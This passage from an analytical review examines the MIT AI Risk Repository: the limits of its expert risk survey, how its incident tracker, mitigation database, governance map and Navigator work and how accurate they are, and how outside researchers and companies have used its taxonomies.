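The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than others in the field, and they rated only the risks they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They call their results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that margin is wide enough for a forecast of 2% to count as consistent with an estimate of 20%.

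Comparisons between risks are uncertain too, because a different group rated each one. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 125 for AI systems that pursue their own goals. With mitigations, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for environmental harm and 9% for AI systems that pursue their own goals. The difference may reflect who answered as much as the risks themselves. The panel was also geographically unbalanced. Of the 211 experts whose region is listed, 79% were from Europe or North America and two were from Africa.

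The effect of mitigation is even less certain. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another strict new laws. They also did not ask which measures would work. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful with the word "urgent" in Burnham's headline, since urgency depends partly on whether anyone can do something about a risk.

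The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's many co-authors worked there. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence how they collected, analyzed or reported the data, which they have made public.

Despite these weaknesses, the survey is a better guide to priorities than the number of entries, because its respondents rated harm. But they rated whole subdomains, so the survey cannot rank individual entries. For example, a government's autonomous weapons program and a lone criminal with a chatbot share one score.

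### Choices about what to name and measure

In September 2026, Domino and Weedon objected that risk taxonomies reflect choices about what to name and measure. The objection applies to both the repository's counts and the expert survey. Multi-agent risks had no share of version 1's entries because the category did not exist. If the team had merged toxic content with false information, the combined subdomain would have had about 11% of version 4's entries, the largest share of any subdomain.

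The experts could rate only the 24 risks that the repository team had named, and none of the ten kinds of harm on the rating scale directly covered harm to AI systems. The researchers told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights when they rated AI welfare, and many found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn that its low ratings do not mean the experts thought it unimportant.

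They acknowledge that the survey probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. Animals have no subdomain in the taxonomy and no column of their own on the severity scale, so harm to them could not have ranked near the top, however serious the experts thought it was.

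## What has been built on the repository?

Most tools that build on the repository reuse its taxonomies rather than its 1,725 entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used the taxonomies to classify incidents, safety measures, laws and company reports, and outside researchers have applied them to other material. The table lists the initiative's main tools.

| Tool | What it contains | Link to the list of risks |
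|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 reported incidents | Domain, subdomain and causal codes for each incident |
| AI Risk Mitigation Repository | 2,206 proposed safety measures | A code for the risk that each measure addresses |
| AI Governance Map | Over 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents | A rating of how well each document covers the subdomains |
| AI Risk Navigator | Several of the initiative's datasets | A page for each domain and subdomain |

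These links lead to kinds of risk rather than single entries, so a user who starts from one entry has to look up which incidents or laws share its subdomain.

### The AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Tracker covers harm that has already happened, which the repository does not record. Its material comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports about harms and near harms from AI. One case it listed in September 2026 concerns an Australian patient whose doctor used an AI program to write up her appointment. The program reportedly added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

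Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the first public version of the tracker processed each incident:

1. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet read the reports, summarized them and identified the harms.
2. It then chose a domain, a subdomain and the three causal codes.
3. In a separate request, the model rated the severity of each harm. It saw only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.
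4. The software stored a short reason for every choice, so that people could investigate errors.

Under the written definitions, the mushroom case is probably an unintentional error by an AI system after deployment and fits the subdomain on false information. Lack of capability would also be reasonable, but each incident in the tracker has only one domain. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge that incidents often span several.

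Mylius added the severity ratings because the Domain Taxonomy has no categories for deaths, financial losses or damaged property. The first scale covered ten types of harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13, including psychological harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A company called Arcola AI runs the current system, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

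### How accurate are the tracker's codes?

Early spot checks by Mylius suggested that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and settled on final answers. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those answers. A model passed if it matched the final answers at least as often as the two reviewers had agreed with each other before the discussion.

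All eight models passed easily on the causal codes. On domains, most scored close to the pass mark, and on subdomains, the models that failed missed it by about one incident. They did worst on a task unrelated to the repository, choosing a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, where four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions for that task, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on everything.

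A model can reach the pass mark while making many more mistakes than the reviewers. Suppose each reviewer classifies 80% of incidents correctly and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on only about 65% of incidents, so a model can pass with 65% correct answers, making nearly twice as many mistakes as either reviewer. The problem is worse for severity, where the two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

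The test also used only ten incidents, so it left at least 14 of the 24 subdomains unexamined. The team improved its instructions on the same ten incidents it then used to measure the improvement, and it plans a larger study with separate cases. For now, the test gives some reason to trust the broad domains and the causal codes, but much less to trust a count for a particular subdomain.

### What voluntary reporting leaves out

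Even if every incident were coded perfectly, the tracker would still depend on what people choose to report. A father who gets a call from a clone of his daughter's voice will probably learn that it was a fraud, and a journalist can write about it. A woman ranked too low by a hiring program may never find out that a program was involved. Cases like the father's are therefore more likely to reach the database, regardless of which kind is more common.

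This makes the tracker's trends hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving lack of capability fell. Around half of reported incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices. AI fraud may well be growing, but the falling share of capability failures does not show that AI has become more reliable. If reports of fraud rise from 50 to 150 and reports of capability failures stay at 50, capability failures fall from half of the total to a quarter.

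Reports can also arrive years late. One of the newest additions in September 2026 was the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used license-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. A local television station had covered his arrest in October 2022.

The tracker rates individual incidents, so it does not capture harms with no single event to report, such as job losses that build up across thousands of workplaces. On its page of automatic classifications, the AI Incident Database shows 283 incidents under malicious actors, 261 under AI system safety, 219 under discrimination, 109 under misinformation and 76 under privacy. Socioeconomic and environmental harms are not among these five, although that domain has 19% of the repository's entries. Their absence is only weak evidence that authors exaggerate them, because such harms are hard to detect with an incident database.

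### The mitigation database

The AI Risk Mitigation Repository lists measures that people have proposed for reducing AI risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) described a first version with 831 measures from 13 frameworks. The current version has 2,206 from 47 frameworks, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*. To find them, the team screened over 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for suggestions. Like the original repository, it excludes documents about a single sector or risk.

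Each measure has codes for its aim, how it brings about change, who should carry it out, at what stage, and which risk it addresses. A company whose list of risks includes privacy leaks can filter by risk to see what authors recommend. Language models helped assign the codes, and the team checked them against human reviewers.

The database shows what authors propose, not what organizations do or what works. A company might find dozens of measures against leaks without learning which one prevents the most leaks. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) comes closer to showing what organizations do by extending the initiative's mitigation taxonomy to cover responses that public sources report after real incidents, but it doesn't measure whether those responses reduced harm.

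### The governance map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify laws and policies by the risks they cover. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by CSET at Georgetown University. In the pilot, the two teams compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET reports that the teams then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents.

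The subdomains with the most coverage include security weaknesses, privacy, lack of transparency and governance failure. Those with the least include AI welfare, multi-agent risks, power centralization and environmental harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

The finding that governance failure is well covered is probably wrong. Almost every AI law discusses oversight, and the model tends to overstate coverage when a text contains such language. On one version of the map's page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model does not interpret the category reliably enough to support the finding. CSET's summary of the pilot lists governance failure first among the most covered risks, without that warning.

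The low-ranking subdomains also need careful interpretation, because most of the documents are American, the majority of them federal, and many are proposals. The map can suggest what lawmakers in Washington have written little about, but it is less informative about the law in Europe or China.

### The Navigator

The AI Risk Navigator puts these datasets next to each other. Its page on fraud shows the definition, the matching risks from the literature, reported incidents and relevant governance documents. Michaels and colleagues leave readers to draw the connections themselves because the datasets differ too much for simple comparisons. For example, an incident has one domain, while a law can cover many subdomains.

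A subdomain might have many entries in the repository but few incidents and little legislation. Lawmakers may have neglected it, the harm may be hard to report, or the relevant laws may be in countries that the archive barely covers. The Navigator can help a researcher notice this pattern, but not determine which explanation is right. When the Navigator opened, Michaels was still exploring a systematic way to connect each risk with measures that reduce it.

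### Who else uses the repository?

The clearest example of commercial use is Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI. Its Harmonized Controls Framework links regulations to risks and to controls, which are measures an organization can take. Ian Eisenberg, the company's head of AI, says in a testimonial for the MIT AI Risk Initiative that the repository gave Credo AI "a structured starting point" for its own risk taxonomy.

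Credo AI describes a smaller role for the repository. Eisenberg and Sanders (2026), in *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free*, describe 80 risk scenarios in 16 categories, so the company did not simply adopt the repository's seven domains or 24 subdomains. They count the repository among public sources of "raw material" and present the links between risks, rules and controls as Credo AI's contribution. The two accounts are compatible, since a product can start from a public list and add most of its value later.

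Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, has used the taxonomy to map real incidents and track patterns, according to its head of AI safety governance, Madhu Srikumar. This evidence also comes from a testimonial on the initiative's website. In addition to the citations in the 2025 and 2026 *International AI Safety Reports*, the *2026 World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's results, according to the initiative. A citation shows that the writers knew of the work, but not how much it influenced them.

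Researchers also use the repository as a catalog of risks. *LITMUS* (2026), which matches uses of AI with summaries of their risks, drew the risks for its experiments from the repository. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for AI auditors, calls the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". An auditor who finds unfair discrimination listed in the database still has to decide what to measure, on which data, and what result would count as a failure.

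*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, shows how the taxonomies can change when others adopt them. It allows several domains for each incident, while the tracker allows only one. But it drops the causal code "Other", leaving eight combinations of cause, intent and timing. If a patient and a chatbot cause a harm together, a coder has to record one of them as the cause. *RiskNet* also has 25 subdomains where the repository has 24, so anyone combining the two datasets should check the categories first.

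### What worries state AI committees

The most detailed independent application is *Regulating AI*, by researchers at the University of Washington and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and 18 of these had published reports. One researcher matched every risk in the 18 reports to the repository's subdomains, discussing cases with colleagues as needed. The table shows the five subdomains in which the study found a significant difference.

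| Subdomain | Share of repository documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The last gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If state committees mentioned AI systems with goals of their own as often as the repository's sources do, the probability that none of 18 reports would mention them would be less than 1 in 100,000. But the repository's sources exist to list risks, while a state committee may spend most of its report on jobs and public services. The difference in what the documents discuss may therefore not reflect a difference in what their authors believe.

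The first gap may exist partly because the study's researchers counted some risks under several subdomains, which the repository's coders could not do. For example, the researchers counted one statement, that biased training data can lead to unequal outcomes, under both unfair discrimination and unequal performance.

The statistics are also less certain than they look. An overall test found a significant difference between the two sets of documents (p = 0.015), but it treats every mention as independent, even though one report can contribute many mentions. The researchers also flagged five of the 24 individual subdomains, but their threshold would flag roughly one in five by chance, which is about five. The transparency gap is the weakest, with nine reports where one would expect six.

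The study also contains small errors. It gives the figure for cyberattacks as 13% in the text and 16% in the table. With 18 reports, the nearest possible figure is three reports, or 17%. It also describes the repository as "over 700 risks" from 65 documents, which combines the first version's risk count with the third version's document count.

### One company's safety policy

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses the repository's subdomains to examine OpenAI's April 2025 policy on severe risks. The policy prioritizes testing for biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues conclude that it does not prioritize testing for 21 of the 24 subdomains. Saeri helped build the repository, so this is not an independent use of it.

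The figure is a fair description of the policy's scope but a poor measure of its quality. OpenAI wrote the policy for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and calls it one part of its safety work, so it would not be expected to cover risks such as student plagiarism. The count also depends on how the taxonomy groups risks. Biological weapons and cyberattacks share a subdomain, so two of OpenAI's three priorities count as one. A stronger criticism from Coggins and colleagues, which does not depend on the count, is that the policy lets OpenAI's chief executive reject the recommendations of its safety advisers.

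### Has the repository changed how anyone manages risk?

The initiative has good evidence that many people have seen its work. It reports more than 370,000 website users, 800,000 page views, 360 citations and 50 presentations and other engagements, including talks at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. NIST's website hosts slides from one such talk by Thompson. The web figures cover all the initiative's projects and average only about two page views per user, so many visitors probably left quickly.

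No study appears to show that using the repository changed how an organization found or managed risks. The closest evidence is testimonials, such as one from Geoffrey Schaefer of the defense contractor Leidos, who calls the repository "a key anchor" in his governance work. But the initiative chose which testimonials to publish, and none of the people quoted identifies a risk that an organization would otherwise have missed.

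Saeri and colleagues studied company disclosures but not which companies used the repository, so their study doesn't fill this gap. They found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks at all, and estimated the figure at 62% for the largest 1,000. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Companies may also manage risks they don't mention in public, or do nothing about risks they do mention.

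The same study cites research on climate reporting that shows what better evidence could look like. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The comparison matters because emissions might have fallen anyway. A comparison would also matter in judging the repository's effects, because companies that choose to use it may already be more careful than others.

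A small experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers could take 40 teams about to review a new AI product, give a randomly chosen half of them the 24 subdomains as a checklist, and let the rest work as usual. Independent experts who did not know which teams had the checklist could then count the serious risks each team found. The researchers would have to check which safeguards the teams had built after the products launched to learn whether the checklist also improved how they managed those risks.
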